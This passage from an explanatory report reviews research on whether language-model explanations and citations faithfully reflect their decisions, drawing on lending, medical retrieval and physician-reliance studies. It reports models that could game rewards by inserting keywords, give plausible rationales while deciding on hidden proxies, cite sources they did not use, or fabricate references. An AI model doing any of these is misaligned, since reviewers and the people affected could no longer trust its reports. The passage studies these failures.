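But a factor can shape both the explanation and the decision without being mentioned in either. The researchers removed applicants' race, ethnicity and sex from the data, but the sample file they print still gives the share of minority residents in the property's neighbourhood (10 per cent). A model could learn to use that figure, write a paragraph about income and then deny the loan. If lenders' past decisions followed the same pattern, the model would receive a reward of 1.

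The sample file concerns an Ohio homeowner with an income of $42,000 who wanted to refinance with a $205,000 loan. The lender had denied the application. The untrained model approved it, whereas LEXMA denied it, saying the income was too low under guidelines on ability to repay and debt relative to income. Cheng and colleagues present this as a "causally aligned" justification. It is more sensible than the untrained model's and agrees with the lender's decision. However, the file listed the debt-to-income ratio as "not applicable", and the model may have learned that files with that entry tend to end in denial. LEXMA's explanation would read the same whether the model relied on the applicant's income or on that entry.

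To help determine whether the explanation was faithful, the researchers could have raised the income to $90,000 or filled in the missing ratio, then run the model again. They could also have replaced the explanation with one that favoured approval and checked whether the decision changed to match. They report no such test for this file or for the system as a whole. Their evidence supports the claim that LEXMA decides better than its starting model and writes explanations that people like. It doesn't establish whether those explanations are faithful, which a bank that sent them to applicants would still have to find out.

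### Rewards aimed at faithfulness

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) made faithfulness one of the goals of training in *ReFIne*. Their models, versions of Qwen3 with up to eight billion weights, solve mathematical problems in labelled sections: what the problem asks, the facts it gives, a plan, the working, the answer, and an assessment with a confidence score. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on about 8,000 examples, then applied GRPO with a reward in four equal parts. One part is for a correct answer, another is for labels in the right order, and a third depends on the confidence score. For this third part, a model that is 80 per cent confident receives 0.96 if it is right and 0.36 if it is wrong.

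The fourth part of the reward is meant to tie the working to the sections before it. It gives a third of a point for each of the words "understanding", "facts" and "plan" that appears in the working, so a model could earn the points just by including them. To check for this, the researchers had another company's model judge the references, and it rated 92 to 98 per cent of them relevant in context, which makes empty padding unlikely. But a model can still earn the reward by mentioning facts without using them.

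The evaluation tested more than the reward did. The researchers gave each problem to a model twice, the second time with a line saying that a professor had indicated the answer. When this hint turned a wrong answer into a right one, they checked whether the model acknowledged the hint. On one set of competition problems, the largest ReFIne model did so 96 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for a comparison model trained only for correct answers. On graduate-level science questions, the rates were 86 and 82 per cent. The smallest ReFIne model acknowledged hints less often than the original Qwen3 on three of the four test sets.

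In another test, the researchers took problems that a model had solved, multiplied every number in its opening sections by a random factor between 2 and 5, and had it redo the working. The smallest model then failed on up to half of the problems, while the largest failed on only 4 to 19 per cent. Manual inspection suggested that larger models often returned to the original question and detected the discrepancy. This helps accuracy, but it means that the facts listed for a reviewer do not fully determine the answer. Sun, Yan and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether the written reasoning reflects the model's internal computation. The training also lowered accuracy on one harder set of competition problems, where the largest ReFIne model solved 57 per cent and the comparison model solved 68 per cent.

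Later work includes the test in the reward. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward that depends on how the model's own decisions change when the input changes. Training therefore repeats a check close to the one the loan officer made with the courier's file. On datasets outside the training material, the resulting model scored 0.691 on a correlation measure of faithfulness whose maximum is 1. That score is substantial, but many explanations still don't match the model's decisions.

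A model can also learn to do well on one test of faithfulness without improving on others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models to prefer the reasoning that scored best on a chosen test. Some tests altered the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the answer changed. Training for one of these tests improved scores on another in 45 of 72 comparisons on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. Training for a different kind of test, which erases the knowledge behind a reasoning step from the model's weights, improved scores on other tests more consistently. A bank that buys a model "trained for faithfulness" should therefore ask which test the developer used, and then run a different one.

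Fine-tuning for faithful reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), it made the reasoning more faithful on a set of questions about common misconceptions, but accuracy fell by about 20 per cent. The result is two years old and developers have long since replaced the models tested, but it shows that the two aims can conflict. A buyer who looks only at accuracy will tend to choose the less faithful model.

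### Explanations made of shuffled words

An experiment at Amazon casts doubt on whether LEXMA's improved decisions show that the model learned to use the reasons it gives. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) trained a model with seven billion weights to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and relevance. Some versions learned from ratings alone and others from ratings with explanations. The explanations helped in all 18 combinations of six datasets and three qualities.

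The researchers then replaced the explanations with nonsense. In one version, they sampled words from the real explanations by frequency, ignoring word order and the ratings the words had justified. Averaged over seven test sets for naturalness, the squared error was 0.0179 after training on ratings alone, 0.0160 with the sampled words and 0.0124 with real explanations. The sampled words therefore gave about a third of the improvement that real explanations did. Words picked at random from a dictionary helped less, and on several test sets they were no better than no explanation.

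Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra words act as noise that keeps the model from fitting the ratings too closely. The real explanations were clearly the most useful, so their content mattered too. But a gain in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model relies on the reasons it has learned to write, because some of the gain would have come without any reasons. Cheng and colleagues compared LEXMA after each stage of training but did not test a version with scrambled explanations, so nobody knows how much of its improvement depends on what the explanations mean.

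### Side effects

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model already knows. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learned new facts slowly through fine-tuning, and that as they learned them, their tendency to invent answers rose in proportion. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 8,000 facts they already knew and 8,000 they didn't, then tested them on other facts they had known before. Accuracy on these other facts fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak, but held steady when the training material contained only familiar facts.

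The new facts interfere with old ones that resemble them. After a model learned that "Bergadena", an invented city, is in Greece, it began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers used random strings of characters instead of city-like names, there was almost no damage, even with a million new facts. Training through LoRA adapters, as LEXMA does, did not prevent the loss. Self-distillation, which penalises the model for moving away from the probabilities it gave at an earlier point in training, cut the loss to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

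If a bank fine-tunes the model to teach it a new lending policy, the model might learn a new rule on guarantors but start to misstate another rule that it used to get right. Its explanations would be as fluent as before, even when they cited the wrong rule. To reduce this risk, the bank can use self-distillation, or it can keep the policy out of the weights and retrieve the current text for each loan application.

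Fine-tuning may also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its answer. Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, fine-tuned three models on medical, mathematical and common-sense questions, mostly with answers that contained no reasoning. They then had the models write out their reasoning, cut it off partway through and asked for the answer. If the answer stayed the same, the missing steps probably had little effect on it. On average the reasoning became less faithful after fine-tuning, mainly in the smaller models and very little in GPT-4. Those models are old, but the problem has also appeared with newer training methods. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning for accuracy often made the reasoning of models that interpret images less faithful,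 as judged by another language model. LEXMA's second stage also rewarded accuracy alone, which is one more reason to test its explanations before relying on them.

A fine-tuned model doesn't record which training cases shaped a decision. If one mortgage file raises a weight by 0.03 and the next lowers it by 0.01, the adapter stores only the net change of 0.02. An officer who suspects that LEXMA learned a faulty pattern from a particular lender's denials can't look up which cases caused it. The direct way to measure a case's influence is to leave it out, train again and compare the results. LEXMA's second stage took 30 hours, so repeating it once for each of its 15,000 cases would take about 51 years on the same two graphics cards.

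## Tracing an answer to its sources: an audit of medical retrieval

Unlike fine-tuning, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can give a reviewer provenance, a record of the source of each claim. The model cites the passages it received, and the reviewer can open them. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable this record is by having 18 medical experts check each stage, from the search to the finished answer.

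### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the bank's lending policy is too long to paste into every prompt, so the bank sets up retrieval for applications like the courier's. Software first splits the policy and the bank's other documents into passages of, say, 100 tokens. A smaller model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector q in the same way, and scores each passage p by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results:

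score = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_d p_d

If the vectors have length 1, this is their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In an invented example with three numbers per vector, the question "How long must a self-employed applicant have traded?" becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Passage | Vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy clause on trading history | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
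| Advertisement for self-employed customers | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Policy clause on guarantors | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

If the software passes on the two best passages, the model receives the 24-month rule and an advertisement, but not the clause that lets a guarantor make up for a short history. The model could then refuse an applicant whose guarantor has signed, and cite a real clause that fully supports its stated reason.

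Next, the software numbers the chosen passages and puts them in the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to cite. The model writes its answer token by token, predicting a marker such as "[1]" the same way it predicts any other text. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes some other systems that write the whole answer first and then search for documents to support it, so the citations cannot show where the answer came from. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere built for retrieval. It predicts which passages are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with them.

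Provenance can get lost at every step. Splitting a document can separate a rule from its exception or its date. A vector captures the subject of a passage better than its exact claim, and the cut-off after ranking discards low-scoring passages. The bank can log the passages and their scores, so an auditor could discover that the guarantor clause never reached the model. No such log exists for how the model writes the answer, because the same arithmetic combines the passages with what the model learned in training.

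### Eighteen experts and 80,482 judgments

Kim and colleagues used 100 questions that patients had put to doctors online and 100 case questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. From experts' answers to these questions came 1,924 "must-have" statements, the facts an adequate answer needs. The retrieval system searched 23.9 million articles from the PubMed database, as well as textbooks, clinical guidelines and Wikipedia. For each question, it passed the 16 best-ranked passages to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. Both models also answered each question without retrieval, for a total of 800 answers.

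Nine medical students compared the passages and references with the must-have statements. Nine residents and clinical fellows judged the answers without knowing which model had written them or whether it had used retrieval. Together they made 80,482 judgments.

The search performed poorly. Only 21.8 per cent of the retrieved passages contained any must-have fact, and for 31 per cent of the questions, none of the 16 passages did. Together, the passages covered 40.7 per cent of the must-have statements. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved passages about Poison Ivy, the comic-book character, and Llama used them in its answer.

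The models then cited many irrelevant passages and left out many relevant ones.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cited passages that were relevant (precision) | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited (recall) | 48.5% | 27.4% |
| Must-have statements covered by cited passages | 30.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers with no factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
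| Answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |
| Change in share of individual statements that were factual | −1.6 points | −1.9 points |
| Change in coverage of must-have statements | −0.3 points | −5.3 points |

GPT-4o's fall from 68 to 62 per cent is a difference of 12 answers out of 200, and the experts agreed only moderately about what was factual. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but retrieval clearly did not bring the improvement people expect from it.

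Llama's coverage fell most for must-have facts that no retrieved passage supported, from 46.7 per cent without retrieval to 39.4 per cent with it. Llama seems to have left out facts that it would otherwise have given, perhaps because it focused on what the passages covered. For facts where it received supporting evidence and cited it, coverage rose from 51.9 to 57.1 per cent. A reviewer can open every citation and still miss an omission, because the answer has no sentence about the missing fact.

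Kim and colleagues then combined two fixes. In the first, the model answers the question without retrieval, and its written reasoning becomes the search query. In the second, a filter removes irrelevant passages before the model sees them. The filter is a copy of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 3,200 of the experts' relevance judgments. The researchers tested the fixes on 2,374 questions from five medical question sets and on 1,278 cases published in the journal JAMA. A revised version of the study includes GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

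| Model and test | Ordinary retrieval | With both fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, question sets | +2.1 | +6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JAMA cases | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| GPT-4o, question sets | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-4o, JAMA cases | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4, question sets | −2.6 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, JAMA cases | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The strongest model did best without retrieval, probably because its training data already covered most of what the library contained. Retrieval is more likely to help with information that could not have been in any model's training data, such as a guideline published last month or a patient's own records, and these tests contained little of either.

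Even with both fixes, 36.3 per cent of the passages that Llama cited in a sample of JAMA cases were irrelevant. The first fix also has a drawback for provenance, because the model drafts an answer before the search, which then favours passages that resemble that draft. In one pediatric case, the model's initial reasoning pointed to parvovirus B19, so the search focused on that virus and found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, and a doctor who opened the sources would have seen a selection shaped by the model's first guess.

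### Does the source exist, and does it support the sentence?

In the medical audit, 11.1 per cent of GPT-4o's references and 34.5 per cent of Llama's matched no passage the system had retrieved. The researchers searched for a subset of these and could not confirm the existence of 13.3 per cent of GPT-4o's and 77.2 per cent of Llama's. Software can easily catch such references by rejecting any citation that doesn't point to a retrieved passage.

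Many people skip even this check. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court has reached 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026.

Even when a source is real, someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it. GPT-4o told one patient that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study of how the body processes the drug. The study existed and had used 400 mg, but it did not address which dose was safe. The same problem arises in law. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) points out that a genuine authority may not support the claim it is cited for.

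The best-known audit of legal products, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 per cent of the time. It tested 2024 products, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) calls the study outdated and says its headline results are far from what current tools achieve.

Models reliably detect cases that don't exist, but not wrong page references or misrepresented content, according to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI. Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, working as an agent that could look things up, caught 84.4 per cent of the errors, but its F1 score of 55 per cent implies that roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms.

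Dividing research among several models adds another point at which claims can lose the support of their sources. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) describes a research agent that made up a procedure, including commands, for a Google cloud service and cited the service's real documentation. In another case, an agent attached unsupported statistics to a pension report, and a second agent copied both the figures and the citation into the final text. The second agent copied its notes accurately, so anyone who checked only that step would have found nothing wrong.

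A source can also be real and support the sentence but still be weak evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines and ran the cited pages through a detector of AI-written text, which flagged about 16 per cent of the unique sources. Detectors make mistakes, but if the figure is roughly right, a reviewer who follows a citation will fairly often be checking a model's answer against text that was also written by a model.

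### Did the model use the source?

Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this from memory, find a passage that agrees, and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization. The reader would see the same sentence and citation if the model had relied on the passage.

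To detect it, they had Command R+ answer questions from five Wikipedia passages, copied a short phrase from the answer into a different passage, and ran the model again. Words such as "Emperor penguin" added to the end of an unrelated text are not evidence for the answer, so a model that uses its sources properly should ignore them. The model cited the altered document in 12 per cent of cases when the researchers added the phrase to a random document, and in 57 per cent when they added it to a passage that the model had judged relevant but not cited.

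Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and added a control that measured how often the model would have cited the passage anyway. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article about him. When the researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model cited the summary instead, although the Ledger article was still there. Citations moved in this way for 9 to 15 per cent of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and 3 per cent on a set based on other web pages.

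Three versions of the model that developers had trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer correctly did no better, and one did slightly worse. The reward, like the one for LEXMA's lending decisions, did not depend on whether a citation was faithful. However, Khan and Bhuyan concede that a model told to answer from the passages might cite the altered one to follow that instruction, since it now contains the words. Their test shows that citations follow surface wording, but it is weaker evidence that the answers came from memory.

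A more direct test is to change the fact. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a date or other number with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original number, that number must have come from the model's memory, because no passage still contained it. One model dated *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the date in the edited text was 1952.

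Most claims followed the passages, sometimes with absurd results, such as an answer that the first iPhone came out in 1967. The share of claims that came from the model's memory ranged from 1.2 per cent in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3 per cent in the largest, which has 14 billion weights, and was 15.7 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models that cited regularly, between 89 and 100 per cent of the claims from memory had a citation.

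These rates depend on how far the researchers moved the date. When they moved it by only two to five years, the largest Qwen model's rate fell to 8.5 per cent. A model that rejects an impossible date is arguably showing good judgment. In about a quarter of its answers overall, the largest Qwen model gave the false date but also warned that the source looked wrong. This is the most helpful response for a reviewer, who learns that there is a conflict and where to look.

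Abbas and colleagues also tried the standard automatic check, in which a separate model estimates whether a passage supports a sentence. It did no better than chance at identifying whether a claim came from the answering model's memory or from the passages. In ordinary use, the memory and the passage usually agree, so comparing the sentence with the passage cannot show which source the answering model relied on.

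*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) suggests how this can happen inside a model. Van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which changed its tendency to cite. A match between names, such as "Uganda" in both the question and the document, had a strong effect. The values at the answer word itself were not among the most influential, so the model may compute whether to cite partly in parallel with the answer. The experiment covered one small model and single-fact questions, and longer answers may work differently.

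For a single file, a loan officer can rely on a real and relevant clause whether or not the model used it. This becomes risky when the document changes. Suppose the bank cuts the required trading history from 24 months to 12. A model that uses the retrieved clause will approve the courier, but one that learned the old rule in fine-tuning may keep refusing her and cite the new clause as its reason. After a year of sound citations, the officer may no longer open them. The CORA study looks at how 46 physicians respond to answers with citations. Before relying on the system, the bank can test whether the model uses the clause by editing the number in it and checking that the recommendations change.

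### Quotation, compression and inference

A citation can pass all of these checks and still leave open how the sentence follows from the source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained Qwen3-8B to link each sentence of an answer to particular source sentences and to label each link. A quotation copies the source with at most small changes, a compression condenses one or more source sentences, and an inference draws a conclusion that the sources imply but do not state. The courier's recommendation could contain all three:

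| Sentence | Label |
|---|---|
| The applicant has traded for 14 months. | Quotation from her file |
| Self-employed applicants need two years' trading or a guarantor. | Compression of two policy clauses |
| The bank should refuse this application. | Inference from the file and the policy |

GPT-4o proposed the labels for the training examples, and human experts checked them. After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers applied GRPO, also used to train LEXMA, and rewarded the model for matching both the wording and the labelled links of a reference answer. They compared the trained model with 14 others, using another language model to score each type of link from 0 to 5.

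| Model | Quotation | Compression | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | 4.43 | 2.45 | 1.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.33 | 1.09 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 3.42 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5 | 2.39 | 1.97 | 0.29 |

Inference was the weakest type for most of the models, including GenProve, although a few small models did worse on compression. Human raters also gave GenProve its lowest mark, 1.94, for inference. The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a model got 0 when the reference answer contained an inference and the model's answer didn't use that label, even if the model had found the right source. Newer models may well do better.

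Even with better labels, the reviewer would not have a full explanation. GenProve rewards links that match the experts' links, so the model could learn to cite a suitable source sentence that had no effect on its answer. From the label "inference", the officer learns that there is a step to check, but not what the step is. The courier's file and the two policy clauses would be the right sources for a recommendation to refuse her, but a model that mistakenly approved her could cite the same ones. In the ibuprofen answer, the error was to conclude from a study that used 400 mg that 400 mg was safest, and a list of sources doesn't show that step. For the courier, the missing step is the comparison of her file with the rule and its exception, which a person or the model has to write out.

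## Forty-six physicians reading citations: the CORA study

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to judge whether a model's citations supported its answers. The physicians answered questions about skin disease, saw the answer and citations from a retrieval system called CORA, and could then change their own answers. They got more questions right after seeing CORA's output. But when CORA's answer was wrong and a citation seemed to support it, physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases.

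### How CORA finds its sources

Researchers at the German Cancer Research Center developed CORA, short for Citation-Oriented Retrieval Assistant. For the multiple-choice questions in this study, it searched 72 European clinical guidelines and a standard dermatology textbook. A language model plans the search and may split the question into two or three narrower ones. The software fetches the 50 passages with the highest similarity scores, and the model rates whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it writes down what is missing, rewords the query and searches again, for up to three rounds. Another model then ranks all the passages found. The ten best go to the model that writes the answer, which is instructed to use only those passages and to list the ones it used.

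On multiple-choice questions, the answering model returns only a letter, so the physician sees an answer and some passages but no explanation connecting them.

Chanda and colleagues first tested five models with and without this retrieval. The strongest, GPT-5, barely improved, from 92.7 to 93.0 per cent, while the weakest, Gemma 3, rose from 76.9 to 85.5 per cent. The gains were larger on case reports published after the models' training data ended, with GPT-5 rising from 77.1 to 80.5 per cent and Gemma 3 from 37.5 to 60.2 per cent. All these figures cover only questions for which the search model rated its own results sufficient, less than half of each set.

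### Sixteen questions each

The physicians came from 21 countries and all worked in dermatology. Twenty of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 questions from a pool of 320, making 736 decisions in total. The researchers expected a session to last 20 to 30 minutes, or less than two minutes per question. CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers.

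For each question, the physician first chose an answer unaided. The physician then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted and the titles of the guidelines and textbook removed, and rated each passage as supporting or not supporting CORA's answer. Every rating had a reminder above it to judge support separately from whether the physician thought the answer was correct. After the ratings, the physician kept or changed the original answer. Nobody told the physicians whether CORA was right, and the invitation did not mention that some of CORA's answers would be wrong.

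The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, while 498 answers stayed right and 105 stayed wrong. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one did worse.

The study had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so a second look might account for some of the improvement. It seems to account for little, because all 110 corrections came on questions that CORA had answered correctly. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, no physician found the right answer, although a second look alone should have produced a few corrections there too.

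### Two rates of reliance

Higher average accuracy can conceal a growing tendency to accept wrong advice. Chanda and colleagues therefore used two rates that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed in 2023. Both depend on who was right before the physician saw CORA's answer. These counts follow from the published results:

| Physician's first answer | CORA right | CORA wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
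| Right | 473 | 48 | 521 |
| Wrong | 171 | 44 | 215 |
| Total | 644 | 92 | 736 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a physician who was wrong adopted CORA's right answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which a physician who was right kept that answer when CORA gave a wrong one.

RAIR = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

RSR = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

Ideally, RAIR and RSR would both be 100 per cent. A physician who always copied CORA would have a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero, and one who tossed a coin at each disagreement would have about 50 per cent on both. The physicians did only slightly better than coin-tossing would. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that research on their validity across fields is still limited.

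The RSR figure implies that 17 of the 23 harmful changes happened when CORA was wrong and the physician gave up a right answer. That leaves six that happened when CORA had given the same right answer as the physician. These may have been slips or second thoughts.

CORA alone was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent. After reviewing the sources, the physicians scored about five percentage points lower than they would have by copying every answer.

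### When a citation looks supportive

Chanda and colleagues then divided the decisions by whether the physician had judged at least one citation supportive.

| Behaviour | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own right answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

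Physicians usually accepted a wrong answer when they thought a passage supported it, and almost always resisted it when they saw no support. Those passages could not have established a wrong answer, but a passage about the right disease or drug can easily seem to, as the ibuprofen study that GPT-4o cited did.

The second row covers only 48 decisions. If four more physicians had held firm in the supportive column, the rate would have been 52 per cent instead of 35. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 17 to 53 per cent for the supportive column and from 79 to 100 per cent for the other. These intervals account for each physician answering several questions, but not for several physicians answering the same question, so a few especially misleading questions may have influenced the result. Even so, a gap of 57 points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

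It is much less certain that the citations caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Each physician rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the ratings may partly reflect how persuaded the physician already was. A dermatologist who knows that CORA's answer is wrong will keep her own, and will probably also find the passage unconvincing, despite the reminder to judge the passage separately from the answer. A colleague who only guessed the right answer may switch to CORA's and find the passage convincing. The table could then look much as it does even if the citations had changed neither decision. Physicians' agreement on individual passages was only low to moderate, which also suggests that the ratings depend on the reader as well as the text.

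Other experiments make a causal effect plausible. Chanda and colleagues cite one in which citations raised non-experts' trust in a model's answers even when the researchers picked the citations at random. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) used the same two rates to compare groups given different explanations. People who saw explanations with examples adopted right advice more often than people who saw only which features had mattered. They also resisted wrong advice less often than people who received no explanation. Examples, like citations, give the reader something concrete to compare with the case.

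To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomly pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, or with no passages at all. Chanda and colleagues propose such an experiment.

### Randomised trials with physicians

Researchers have run several randomised trials of physicians working with language models. The first, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared physicians given GPT-4 alongside their usual resources with physicians given the usual resources only. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than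 the physicians without it, so physicians who had access to a good answer did not necessarily use it.

A more structured exchange worked better. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to consult a customised GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion. For those who consulted it afterwards, the model also wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians who consulted the model first scored 85 per cent, while the other group scored 75 per cent unaided and 82 per cent after consulting it. The researchers also found signs that what clinicians typed in influenced the model's supposedly independent analysis. If so, agreement from such a system is weaker confirmation than it appears.

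Physicians can also ignore good advice. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans, with and without AI, for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. Their plans were better when they could use GPT-5.4, but still worse than those of many AI systems alone. Physicians who used the model exchanged fewer than two messages with it per case on average, and often left out appropriate steps it had suggested. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the result would have been better than both the plans they wrote and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

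These trials measured overall performance. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested what happens when the advice is wrong. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

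Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those given advice with errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment the difference was 14 points. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three altered cases was about twice that. Part of this loss may come from the absence of good advice, because a physician who ignored a wrong recommendation and reasoned alone would also tend to score lower than one who received a right one. The trial therefore shows that wrong advice leads to worse diagnoses than right advice. Because it had no group working without AI, it does not measure precisely how many physicians the wrong advice misled.

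Evidence from ordinary practice is scarcer and somewhat more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' clinical notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the appointment with notes on patients who hadn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two, so the specialists were evidently not copying the model's text wholesale. But this doesn't show how a specialist would respond to a wrong recommendation.

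### Training, warnings and timing

The physicians in Pakistan still sometimes followed bad advice after twenty hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so we don't know whether the training reduced overreliance.

Experience seems to help reviewers resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 27 radiologists who read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The setting was artificial and involved no language model, but a long run of good answers can build the same confidence in a hospital or a bank.

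The clearest improvement came from a warning signal. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a green, amber or red light. The rating averaged assessments by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups received the same errors, so the difference measures the effect of the signals.

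The signals may have worked mainly because they added the information that three other models had checked the recommendation. Wu and colleagues found that models from different companies make partly different mistakes and can catch some of each other's. But if all three share a mistake, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and is in much the same position as CORA's users with a convincing citation.

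The form of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. When GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were both wrong, radiologists shown a list of five possible diagnoses gave its incorrect top diagnosis 80.0 per cent of the time. Radiologists gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis 30.6 per cent of the time when shown a short answer and 30.4 per cent when shown step-by-step reasoning. The step-by-step group was the most accurate overall, but no better than the short-answer group at resisting wrong advice. The comparison between formats is rough because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) also cites a randomised study in which biased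 AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Making sources easier to inspect increases trust, but trust is a different outcome from answering correctly. In *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), a study from the same division of the German Cancer Research Center, 30 urologists compared ChatGPT with a chatbot that showed its references and previews of the source text. They rated the second system higher for verifiability (84 versus 35 per cent) and preferred it for trust. CORA's users saw similar material when they abandoned correct answers.

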